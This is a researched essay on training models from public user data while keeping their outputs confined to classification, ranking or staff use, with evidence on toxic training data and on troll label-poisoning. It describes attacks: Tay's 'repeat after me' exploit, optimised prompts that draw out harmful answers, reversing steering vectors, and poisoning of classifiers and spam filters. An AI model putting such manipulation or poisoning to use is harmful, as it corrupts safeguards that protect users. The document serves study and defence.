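# Learning from public data while keeping a model's outputs away from the public

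## What does it mean to learn from the public without speaking to it?

Companies that run online services hold large amounts of data on what people write, click and rate, and they train machine-learning models on it. Some of these models write text for the public, as chatbots do. Others only label posts, rank them, or help the company's own staff. Limiting a model to these jobs keeps it from insulting the public, but it can still cause harm by deleting a comment, ranking a post so low that few people see it, or passing a score to another model.

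### Tay

The best-known case of a model that learned from the public while speaking to it is Tay, a chatbot that talked like a 19-year-old American woman. Microsoft released it on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (New America, 2019) recounts that engineers had built its grasp of language from anonymised public data and lines by professional comedians, and had prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects. Tay was to learn the rest from conversation. *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (Walker, 2016) quotes one of its developers as saying on launch day that the more people talked to Tay, "the smarter she gets".

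Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and 96,000 tweets. By then the bot had praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and abused women by name. The company's explanation changed over the next two days. On Thursday, a statement reported by Ingram (2016) attributed the problem to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". The same day, a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016). On Friday, the head of research, Peter Lee, published an apology, covered in Vanian's *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Lee wrote that the team had filtered and stress-tested Tay, and that a subset of people had exploited a vulnerability in it, which he did not specify.

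Two bloggers attributed most of Tay's offensive tweets to users dictating them. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, went through the message board where much of the trolling began and published a timeline on Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first thread opened at 11:00 on launch day. For hours its members threw abuse at Tay more or less at random, which by Thomas's account did not work. At about 16:50 one user found by chance that if someone typed "repeat after me", Tay would post back whatever came next. Five minutes later instructions appeared on the board. Davi Ottenheimer, in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, reports analysing tens of thousands of tweets and finding that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated. Users then cropped their screenshots so that Tay seemed to have come up with the words itself.

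If that is right, the worst things Tay said involved no learning. Thomas first wrote that the dictated phrases entered Tay's language system and reappeared in later conversations. He withdrew the claim the same day because he had found no evidence for it.

Others disagree. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) holds that Tay also absorbed language from trolls and repeated it unprompted, and Walker wrote much the same at the time. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* found that some of the offensive posts, but not all, were repeats that users had requested. The usual example is Tay's answer to a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist: "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Nobody dictated that answer, but it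 doesn't show that Tay learned it from trolls. Thomas reads it as an ordinary misfire by software that strings together associated words from a large body of text, and that text could have been in place before launch. Microsoft never described its training material more specifically than "public data", and neither Thomas nor Ottenheimer had access to the code.

So the two bloggers are probably right about the ugliest tweets, and the case that Tay learned bigotry from its users in a single day is weaker than its fame suggests. But a chatbot can learn bigotry from its users. Thomas quotes a hobbyist whose chatbot became racist within a day or two. The hobbyist traced the source to one vitriolic user and still saw occasional racist output months later.

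User text can also reach a bot's output without a command or training. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, posted praise of Hitler. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces a statement in which xAI blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. On that account, the model learned nothing new from the posts but took them in as input while composing its public replies.

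### An "obvious" fix and an objection

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, listed fixes he called "obvious" for Microsoft's chatbot Tay in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky*. Microsoft could give Tay a list of terms to avoid, stop it learning from a single user, have a person moderate its posts, or "prevent it from making public utterances based on newly learned material". Under the last rule, Tay could have kept collecting what people typed and kept chatting from what it had already learned, while the new material stayed inside Microsoft.

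Hammond did not think much of any of them because they would make Tay appear smarter "without actually making it smarter". The bot would still have no idea what it was saying. He wanted a system with just enough knowledge to notice when someone was playing with it, and to say so. He also suggested that Tay credit its source whenever it used a newly learned "fact" in public, so that shame would help deter people from misusing it.

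Hammond's objection is correct as a point about intelligence, but it is mostly irrelevant to a developer who wants to protect the public, since nobody expects silence to make a model wise. The objection is stronger when a model that lacks understanding has a job other than talking, a case Hammond did not press. If the model decides which comments to delete, for example, it will make bad decisions, which are harder to capture and share than bad tweets.

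Hammond's list omits another benefit of withholding a model's outputs from the public. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, the computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that if staff had monitored Tay closely enough to keep its offensive output from the public, the attackers could not have known whether they had corrupted it and would have lost the large public audience for their misbehavior.

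### Two separate choices

A developer can decide what a model learns from and, separately, who sees its output. Tay tied these decisions together, and some older chatbots tied them even more tightly. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) describes how Jabberwacky and Cleverbot keep lines that users type and later pose them to other users. Learning and speaking are nearly the same operation in such a system, so it can greet one user with an insult that another user typed.

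A developer can build a system that learns from the public without speaking to it, or one that speaks without learning, such as a scripted bot. Microsoft's later bot Zo still talked to the public but shut down conversations about politics and religion, which restricted its topics. Confinement instead restricts the audience. The developer limits a model to classification, ranking or internal use, so the public never reads text it writes. The model can still train on public interaction data, meaning the messages, posts, clicks, ratings and corrections that people produce while using a service.

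Miller and colleagues made an early argument for this arrangement using the example of Candid, an app for anonymous discussion that launched a few months after Tay. Its founder, Bindu Reddy, explained in an interview in KVPR's *Can Candid Conversations Happen Online Without The Trolls?* (2016) that an algorithm judged whether a post was negative or positive and scored how strong the statement was. If the score passed a cut-off, Candid took the whole post down. The algorithm kept learning as data came in. Miller and colleagues thought this achieved "the same sort of goals as Tay, without the breadth of risk", because the public saw nothing the software generated, and any harm fell only on the person whose post was removed.

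Miller and colleagues base their case on a description of the design from that interview and offer no measurements. They also say little about what the software learns. They say that Candid's algorithm still acquires "a conversational understanding", but telling a threat from a joke is a much narrower skill than answering either one. They count it as a benefit that users would start to moderate themselves once they knew about the cut-off, but the software would then be influencing what people write, even though it composes no sentences itself.

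### Four uses of one forum

Suppose a forum has ten years of comments, along with records of what members clicked and what moderators removed. Its owner could build four things from this data.

One way to use a forum's old comments is to train a chatbot that answers newcomers' questions in the forum's style. This chatbot is a generator, a model that writes text or other content for someone to read. Its basic training task is to predict the next word of each comment, and it learns from bad comments as readily as from good ones.

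Another is an abuse detector, a classifier that labels or scores existing content. The owner pairs each comment with the moderators' decision and trains the model to predict that decision. The New York Times and Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google's parent company, built Moderator from 16 million comments that staff had moderated by hand over ten years. According to Digiday's *How The New York Times moderates 12,000 comments a day*, the Times hoped the system would let it open 80 percent of stories to comments, up from 10 percent. The Washington Post, with about a million comments a month, built ModBot from its own moderators' decisions. Poynter (2017) reports that the engineers trained it with "conflict" comments, on which the algorithm and the human moderators disagreed.

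The owner could also build a feed ranker, which orders or selects existing items. It learns less from wording than from behaviour, such as which threads people opened, answered or scrolled past. A system that picks the best of several thousand stored replies is also a ranker, even though it looks like a chatbot to the person reading the reply.

The last example is a tool for staff. *Needle, Meet Haystack*, by Park and Elmqvist, describes CommentIQ, which rates readers' comments on relevance, readability, profanity and other measures to help newsroom moderators find the good ones. The forum's version might also generate text, such as a summary of a long quarrel for whoever is on shift. Internal use means that only the developer's staff and systems have access. An internal tool can produce any kind of output, and one that writes text still counts as a generator even if it is behind a staff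 login.

### How one network can do all four

The four uses can share most of a single model. A modern language model converts a passage of text into a long list of numbers, h, which encodes features of the passage such as its topic, its tone, and who seems to be addressing whom. Most of the network and most of its training go into computing h. The step from h to a usable output is small by comparison, and this is where the four uses differ.

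To write, the network multiplies h by a table with one row for each word in its vocabulary (strictly, each fragment of a word). That gives every word a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a word, adds it to the passage and runs the whole thing again. To classify, the developer replaces the table with a single row of weights w and a constant b, and computes

1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

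which always lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the estimated probability that the comment is abusive. To rank, the developer computes a score of this kind for every candidate post, perhaps the chance that a given member will open it, and sorts the posts by score. The staff tool can use any of these outputs.

The developer can also skip the replacement, give a chatbot's network a comment followed by the question "Is this abusive?", and read the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" without generating any text. To choose among stored replies, the developer can add up the logarithms of the probabilities the network gives to each word of a reply and pick the reply with the highest total.

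Confinement therefore describes how a developer has connected a network to the world, and no one can infer from it what the network could write. A comment filter from 2017 probably could not have held a conversation whatever its owners did with it, but an abuse detector built on a present-day language model may well be able to once someone puts the original table back.

### What confinement settles and what it leaves open

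Six risks are worth keeping apart. In the table a troll is a user who deliberately supplies bad examples or false labels.

| Risk | What it could look like on the forum | What confinement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or false speech | The chatbot insults a newcomer or invents a rule | Nothing, so far as the public would read the model's own text |
| Corrupted judgement | Trolls report polite comments as abuse until the detector agrees with them | How many false labels it takes, and whether the owner would notice |
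| Disclosure of training text | An outsider works out from the detector's scores that it trained on a particular private message | How much a label, score or selected reply gives away |
| Influence on people | The feed puts the angriest threads on top | How far the order of posts changes what members believe or do |
| Influence on other models | The owner uses the detector's scores to train a new chatbot | How much of the detector's bias the chatbot picks up |
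| Actions from inside the company | A staff tool with moderator powers closes the wrong accounts | What powers the tool has, and who checks its work |

Confinement removes the first risk, because a model cannot offend or mislead the public with text the public never reads. No experiment is needed to establish this, but assessing the other five risks requires evidence. Four of them are forms of indirect influence, meaning effects that a confined model has on people or other models other than through text it shows the public. The fifth, disclosure, is the release of information about the training data.

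Even the guarantee in the first row covers only text the model itself writes. A ranker that picks from stored replies writes nothing, but it can still show a reader a stranger's slur. A one-word label can offend too. Miller and colleagues mention Google Photos, which in 2015 showed users pictures of Black people labelled "gorillas".

The guarantee also ends when the restriction does. On 30 March 2016, a week after Tay's launch, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back on Twitter while testing it out of public view. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop and sent "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft took it offline again.

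## Does text too offensive to imitate make a better classifier?

The case for confining a model rests partly on the premise that data which would make it a worse writer can still make it a better classifier. Researchers have tested this most directly with toxic text, meaning insults, threats, obscenity and hate speech. Models trained on more of it are usually somewhat better at recognising it. But there are now ways to keep much of that benefit in a model that talks to the public, so confinement may not be necessary even if the premise is true.

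### Turning a text predictor into a detector

When a developer first fits a language model with a classifier's weights w and constant b, those numbers are arbitrary, and so are the classifier's answers. Fine-tuning on labelled examples corrects them in four steps:

1. The developer feeds in a comment that a person has labelled, with y = 1 for abusive and y = 0 for harmless.
2. The network computes p, its estimate of the probability that the comment is abusive.
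3. The training software computes the loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. For an abusive comment, the loss is about 0.05 if p was 0.95 and about 3 if p was 0.05.
4. The software works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes that change.

The software repeats this over thousands of comments. Fine-tuning usually changes the whole network, including the layers that compute h, the list of numbers that encodes the passage. A linear probe changes only w and b. It can only draw a flat boundary through the possible values of h, so its accuracy shows how clearly the network already separates toxic text from harmless text.

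Asking the model a yes-or-no question and comparing its scores for "yes" and "no" requires none of this training. Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Toxicity Detection for Free* with Llama Guard, a language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe". They subtracted the score for "safe" from the score for "unsafe", so they could choose how large the difference had to be for a prompt to count as toxic.

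Hu and colleagues then found that a chatbot trained to refuse can be used to detect toxic prompts without being asked the question. When the chat model Llama 2 receives a toxic prompt, words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", get higher scores as the first word of the reply, even when the model goes on to comply. Hu and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to these first-word scores. On a test set of real chatbot prompts, it caught 42.5% of the toxic ones while wrongly flagging one harmless prompt in a thousand. Llama Guard caught 5.3% at the same false-alarm rate, but unlike their classifier, it had not been trained on examples from the same collection.

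### What a toxicity filter takes away

All of these methods are limited by how well h separates toxic from harmless text, and h comes mostly from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text. Developers often filter toxic documents out of that text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this filtering in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), varying the age, sources and filtering of the data.

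For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document with Perspective, a tool from Jigsaw that rates text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). For each of five cut-offs, they removed every document that scored above it and trained a model on the rest. They also tried an "inverse" filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

To test detection, they fine-tuned each model on collections of labelled offensive text and computed an AUC score, which is the chance that the model rates a random toxic text above a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 50%. To test generation, they had each model continue sentence openings and counted the continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more. The changes below are relative to a model trained on all of C4, a large dataset of web text.

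| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Change in detection | Change in toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (inverse filter) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Filtering reduces toxic generation much more than it reduces detection. A cut-off of 0.5 cut toxic generation by about a third and the detection score by less than 2%. Someone building a chatbot would probably accept that trade-off.

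Detection got much worse only under the strictest filter, and mainly on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool detectors. The AUC fell from 84.2 to 75.6 in DynaHate's last round, but only from 91.2 to 89.4 on Social Bias Frames, a collection of offensive and stereotyping posts. The difference matters to a forum owner because abusers who know about a detector will also try to evade it.

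The smaller numbers in the table, such as the inverse filter's gain of 1.4%, could be due to chance. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per setting, and their two sets of detection scores for the unfiltered C4 model differ by up to 1.9 points. The steady decline from one cut-off to the next is better evidence than any single row, and it also appears in the Pile, a second dataset that combines 22 sources.

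A stricter filter also leaves less text to learn from, which could hurt detection by itself. The experiments with "quality" filters are evidence against this explanation. These filters keep documents that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The strictest one removed more than half of C4, and detection rose by 1.8%.

The quality filters raised toxic generation by 7 to 11% at every cut-off. This may be partly because well-edited text is not always polite. In the Pile, the books contained the most profanity and sexual content, yet scored high on quality. That can't be the full explanation, because removing the *highest*-quality documents also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%. Much of the rise comes from one set of prompts about gender, race and religion, on which the margins of error overlap. Even so, a developer shouldn't count on a quality filter to make a generator's output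 less toxic.

Longpre and colleagues also removed the Pile's sources one group at a time. Removing the books or either of two web collections made the model worse at detecting toxic text and less likely to generate it. Removing the group that held chat logs, emails, subtitles and Hacker News posts changed almost nothing, but that group supplied only about 1% of the data, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a company could gain from its own users' messages.

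### Who decides what is toxic?

Perspective was used both to select the documents to remove and to score the models' outputs. A model trained without high-scoring text will produce less of it, whether or not people would find its outputs less offensive.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues had already compared Perspective's scores with human ratings in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), using a model of 1.4 billion parameters. Filtering made the model less toxic on average by both measures. But after strong filtering, most of the outputs that Perspective still rated as likely toxic were false alarms. Under the strictest filter, 30% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

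Filtering also made the model worse at predicting harmless text by or about some groups. The damage was greater for sentences about actresses than about male actors, and greater for tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English. A classifier built on such a model may start out worse at modeling text by or about these groups, and may be more likely to misclassify it as abuse.

The evidence on detection is stronger than the evidence on generation, because the detection tests compare a model's answers with labels that don't come from Perspective. Welbl and colleagues found that detection also got worse after a filter that kept only 22% of the documents. The F1 score of a toxicity classifier built on the model's internal numbers fell from 0.78 to 0.73. F1 combines how many toxic texts a classifier catches with how often the texts it flags are toxic.

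### Adding 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of clean text from C4 constant and added toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, twice on each mixture, varying the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

To measure detection, the researchers showed the models four worked examples and then asked for "yes" or "no" on texts from ToxiGen, a collection about minority groups that includes subtle insults. Detection improved as the share of 4chan data rose. General knowledge barely changed. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing would give 25%, went from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with a 20% share.

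They also trained a linear probe on each of the models' 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Average probe accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one, but the 4chan model had more heads with very high accuracy, which are the useful ones for steering.

Steering means changing a model's internal numbers while it writes. A probe for toxicity gives a direction, v, along which toxic and harmless text differ. Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, which selects the 30 heads with the best probes and pushes their output away from toxicity at every word. In simplified form, it replaces a head's output a with a − αv, where α sets the strength of the push.

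A network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j, where each v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. If toxicity is entangled with medical vocabulary, for example, steering a model away from toxicity also damages its medical vocabulary. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, the entanglement of a rare feature fell as the network was given more examples of it. Li and colleagues suspect that training a real model on 4chan data reduces the entanglement of toxicity in the same way.

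Their results fit that idea. The toxicity scores in the next table come from Perspective and run from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
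| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Training on 4chan made the model more toxic without steering, but with steering it became less toxic than the clean model. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered model's toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

The headline comparison, between the two strongly steered models, unfairly favors the 4chan model because its low toxicity came with a much higher loss. A fairer comparison is between the clean model under strong steering and the 4chan model under medium steering, since their losses are nearly equal. The 4chan model is then less than half as toxic as the clean model on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from the web. Li and colleagues fitted their probes to ToxiGen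 texts, which may explain part of the better result there.

Besides steering, the 4chan data also helped direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This training lowered toxicity on ToxiGen to 38.9 in the clean model and 27.5 in the model with 10% 4chan data. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers gained much less from the 4chan data, scoring 39.3 without it and 37.6 with it.

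### Reading abuse without learning to write it

4chan differs from C4 in more than its insults, so its benefit could have come from slang and the rhythm of forum posts. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of toxic content from that of forum style. They took OLMo 1B near the end of its training and replaced about 5% of the remaining text with Reddit documents that had failed its developers' toxicity filter. A version trained only on the harmless sentences in those documents got no better at recognising toxicity, but the versions that were also given the toxic sentences improved. This is the most relevant result for a company with a forum's worth of old comments, because it comes from ordinary users' posts and suggests that the abuse itself helps a model recognise toxicity.

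Wang and colleagues mainly wanted a model that learns from abuse without learning to produce it. In normal pretraining, the loss for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that word, so training makes the model more likely to write every word in the text, including slurs. Wang and colleagues set the loss to zero for words in toxic sentences but kept those words in the model's input. Suppose a user posts an insult and someone answers "That was uncalled for." The model isn't trained to predict the insult, but to predict the answer it has to encode that an insult came before. A harsher variant uses −log(1 − p) for toxic words, which penalises the model for making them likely.

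Both variants recognised toxicity better than a model trained normally on the same documents, and both wrote far less toxic text. The harsher variant also became somewhat worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts. When Wang and colleagues increased the amount of toxic text in smaller runs, the zero-loss version kept getting better at recognising toxicity, and its toxic output rose much less than under normal training.

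### Is confinement still needed?

Developers can also use such data without confinement by steering a model that has read it, training a model to read it without copying it, or using a separate toxic model to steer a clean one. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) sorts the existing methods into retraining the weights, controlling word choice as the model writes, and steering the model's internal numbers. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) instead rewrites toxic passages before training, which cut toxicity substantially but made the model's writing slightly worse.

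None of these methods is as certain to protect the public as never letting them read the model's text. Li and colleagues attacked their own models with prompts that software had optimised to draw out harmful answers. The attack succeeded on 80% of prompts against the clean model without steering, and on 38.5% against the best-defended model, which was trained on 10% 4chan data and strongly steered. Simple filtering also lets some toxic samples through, and according to *Optimus* (2025), a study of fine-tuning chatbots on conversations, those samples were enough to make the chatbot toxic.

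*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) notes that anyone who can steer a model away from toxicity can also steer it towards toxicity by reversing the steering direction. This requires access to the model's internals, so it is a small worry for a company that keeps the model on its own servers. It is a serious one for a company that publishes the weights, and publishing them would also undo confinement.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to large models, because the pretraining experiments on toxicity described here all used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share of toxic data by experiment. Larger models may also be more toxic to begin with. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites several studies in which smaller models tended to be less toxic. A large chatbot may gain less from extra pretraining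 on toxic text if it already learns a good deal about toxicity from being trained to refuse, as did the Llama 2 model that Hu and colleagues tested.

### Dangerous knowledge is a different case

The evidence favours leaving instructions that could help someone build a weapon out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Their strong filter removed the 8 to 9% of documents that contained two or more terms from a blocklist drawn from biology papers relevant to biological threats. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to train the missing knowledge back in, through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. The best safeguards that developers add after pretraining failed after less than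 a tenth as much of this training.

This protection lasts even if someone steals the weights or connects the model to the public by mistake, which confinement cannot guarantee. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering mostly doesn't weaken the detection of dangerous topics, even if it weakens the detection of toxic text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, deleting individual medical words and phrases from the training text. Filtering reduced the largest model's grasp of medical text so much that an unfiltered model could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Yet linear probes on the filtered models could still tell medical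 words from other words almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew.

Rathi and Radford attribute the apparent conflict with the toxicity results to what each filter removes. A model that has never trained on medical vocabulary can pick it out because it is unfamiliar. Toxic text consists largely of words that also appear in the harmless text the model trained on, so the model has to learn what makes a particular use of them toxic.

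The filtered models struggled when tested on a finer distinction, between papers on neurology and papers on infectious disease. A filtered model could probably recognise that a message is about pathogens, but it would do worse at telling a routine laboratory question from a dangerous one. A developer who needs to tell those questions apart has a reason to train a separate classifier on the dangerous material and keep that classifier away from the public.

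## Can users corrupt a model that only classifies?

Facebook's chatbots attracted a steady stream of trolls. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) report in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* that these users tended to assume the bot was learning live, like Tay, and would soon copy whatever they typed. They gave it highly offensive replies, especially to innocent and common questions. Others asked about sensitive subjects, hoping for an offensive answer they could publicise.

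Meta, formerly Facebook, doesn't let its chatbots learn live. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that the company trains on users' conversations in large batches. This gives staff time to clean the data, but the batches still contain trolls' messages.

Suppose a company uses the same kind of data to train a classifier instead. If a troll succeeds in corrupting it, the classifier will let abuse through or block people who have done nothing wrong, but it won't insult anyone.

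### An experiment with simulated trolls

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SafetyMix, a test that measures this damage. It uses 30,000 messages written by paid workers, 10% of them unsafe. Half of the messages are ordinary text. The workers wrote the other half to try to fool a classifier, for example with insults that contain no swear words. Ju and colleagues assigned about ten messages to each imaginary user and falsified some of the labels to imitate different kinds of troll.

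Each training set had only 200 messages, and half the users were trolls. The classifier was a small language model with 128 million parameters. Ju and colleagues tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages and averaged its error rates on the safe and unsafe messages, so a classifier that called everything safe would have an average error of 50%.

When all users were helpers, who label correctly, the error rate was 4%. The basic troll flips 80% of labels. When half the users were these trolls, about 40% of all labels were false, and the error rate rose to 31%.

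| Users mixed with helpers | What they do | No defence | Suspect users and examples removed | All troll data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Trolls | Flip 80% of labels on ordinary messages | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Master trolls | Flip 80% of labels on hard messages | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | Label ordinary messages at random 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | Mark everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
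| Unsafe trolls | Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | Send only hard abuse, marked safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

The last column is a best case that no real company could reach, because it requires knowing which users are trolls. Even with that knowledge, the error rate with basic trolls was 8% instead of 4%, since removing their data left less to learn from.

Few forums have as many trolls as helpers, so the 31% figure does not predict what a typical forum would see. Ju and colleagues also varied the share of false labels and found that the error rate rose steadily with it, reaching about 50%, no better than guessing, when half of the labels were false. A forum where 2% of reports are malicious should therefore see a much lower error rate.

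### Judging users as well as messages

The defence that cut the error rate from 31% to 12% relies on trolls being repeat offenders. It works like this:

1. Split the data into several parts, and for each part train a model on all the others.
2. Have that model predict the labels in the part it has not seen, and count a mismatch wherever the user's label differs.
3. If a user's share of mismatches is above a threshold, remove everything from that user.
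4. From the remaining users, remove only the messages with mismatches.
5. Train the final classifier on what is left.

Here is an invented example with four users, ten messages each and a threshold of 50%.

| User | False labels | Mismatches | Result | False labels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, a helper | 0 | 1 | 9 messages stay | 0 |
| Ben, an occasional troll | 4 | 3, all on false labels | 7 messages stay | 1 |
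| Cal, a persistent troll | 8 | 6, all on false labels | No messages stay | 0 |
| Dee, a gaslight troll | 10 | 1 | 9 messages stay | 9 |

Judging the user helps in Cal's case because two of Cal's false labels matched the predictions, so a rule that looked at one message at a time would have kept them. In the experiment, such a rule left an error rate of 19%. A rule that could only keep or remove whole users would have kept all four of Ben's false labels, and this approach left an error rate of 23%. Ana loses one good message, the sort of mistake that made the classifier slightly worse when there were no trolls.

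Ju and colleagues also tried a softer version that gives each message a trust score. If p is the predicted probability that a message is unsafe, and y is the user's label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), the label's own score is

f = yp + (1 − y)(1 − p),

which is simply the probability that the model gave to the user's label. The full score is a weighted average of f for this message and the mean f of the user's other messages. With basic trolls this version left an error rate of 15%, and it did no harm when everyone was a helper.

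The defence misses almost everything Dee does. In the gaslight experiment, the helpers sent only ordinary messages, so every piece of hard abuse in the data came from a troll and carried the label "safe". A model trained on that data predicts "safe" for Dee's messages too, so Dee looks trustworthy. The model may also predict "safe" for abuse that helpers labelled correctly, and the defence then removes those correct labels. When Ju and colleagues removed messages one at a time, just 29% of what they removed was troll data, and they caught only 12% of the troll data. All the removal methods ended with error rates between 28% and 38%, worse than the 21% with no defence.

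That can't be the whole explanation. In this setting, the method that removes whole users discarded only troll data, and caught 63% of it, yet it had the highest error rate, 38%. Ju and colleagues don't explain this result, but they suspect that part of the problem is the lack of any correctly labelled hard abuse. If so, a developer could help by having trusted staff label some.

### What real users do

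Ju and colleagues also sampled conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Paid workers judged 31% of the human messages to be poor. They judged 42% of the poor messages, or about 13% of all the human messages, to be rude or inappropriate. Most of the other poor messages were off topic or made no sense. On 527 messages from 81 conversations, considering a user's other messages again helped to identify the poor ones.

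This supports the idea that trolls are repeat offenders, but the users in this sample had not labelled anything, so it is weak evidence of how often people lie when a company asks them what is abusive.

A follow-up by Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, provides better evidence. Paid workers checked 2,272 chatbot messages that users had flagged as inappropriate and judged 46% of them to be good. Trolls were only a small part of the reason, so a company that removed every troll would still have very unreliable flags. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. Of the messages that users flagged as inappropriate, 50% were good in adversarial conversations, compared with 44% in standard ones.

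Users can also reward bad behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real case in which someone praised a chatbot for answers that broke its safety rules. Developers may keep such examples. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta's researchers trained a scoring model on "Love" reactions to the company's AI assistant and kept the adversarial examples, partly because they worried that filtering would introduce new biases. But they paired the scoring model with a separate model that penalises harmful answers.

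### Poisoned spam filters

Email filters have faced poisoning for much longer. Poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data to change its behaviour. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) distinguished attempts to get spam delivered from attempts to make filters treat innocent words as signs of spam.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, worked on the innocent words. Their target was SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads, which scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Let S and H be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and s and h the numbers that contain a given word. The word's raw score is

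Hs / (Hs + Sh).

Suppose a company has trained its filter on 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "tender" appears in 20 spam messages and 80 legitimate ones. The word's spam score is 0.20. An attacker then sends 100 junk emails containing "tender", and the company correctly labels them as spam. The score rises to about 0.60, and the filter starts to treat genuine tenders as suspicious.

Nelson and colleagues filled their attack emails with whole dictionaries. When these emails made up 1% of 10,000 training messages, the filter blocked so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from it. The 1% figure is a little misleading because the emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as much text as all the original mail.

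A narrower attack needs less text and is harder to notice. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who tries to keep competing bids from reaching a customer by sending junk mail full of words that a rival's bid is likely to contain. In their tests, guessing 30% of the words in each target message was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets. The customer would probably never find out, since people rarely look in the spam folder.

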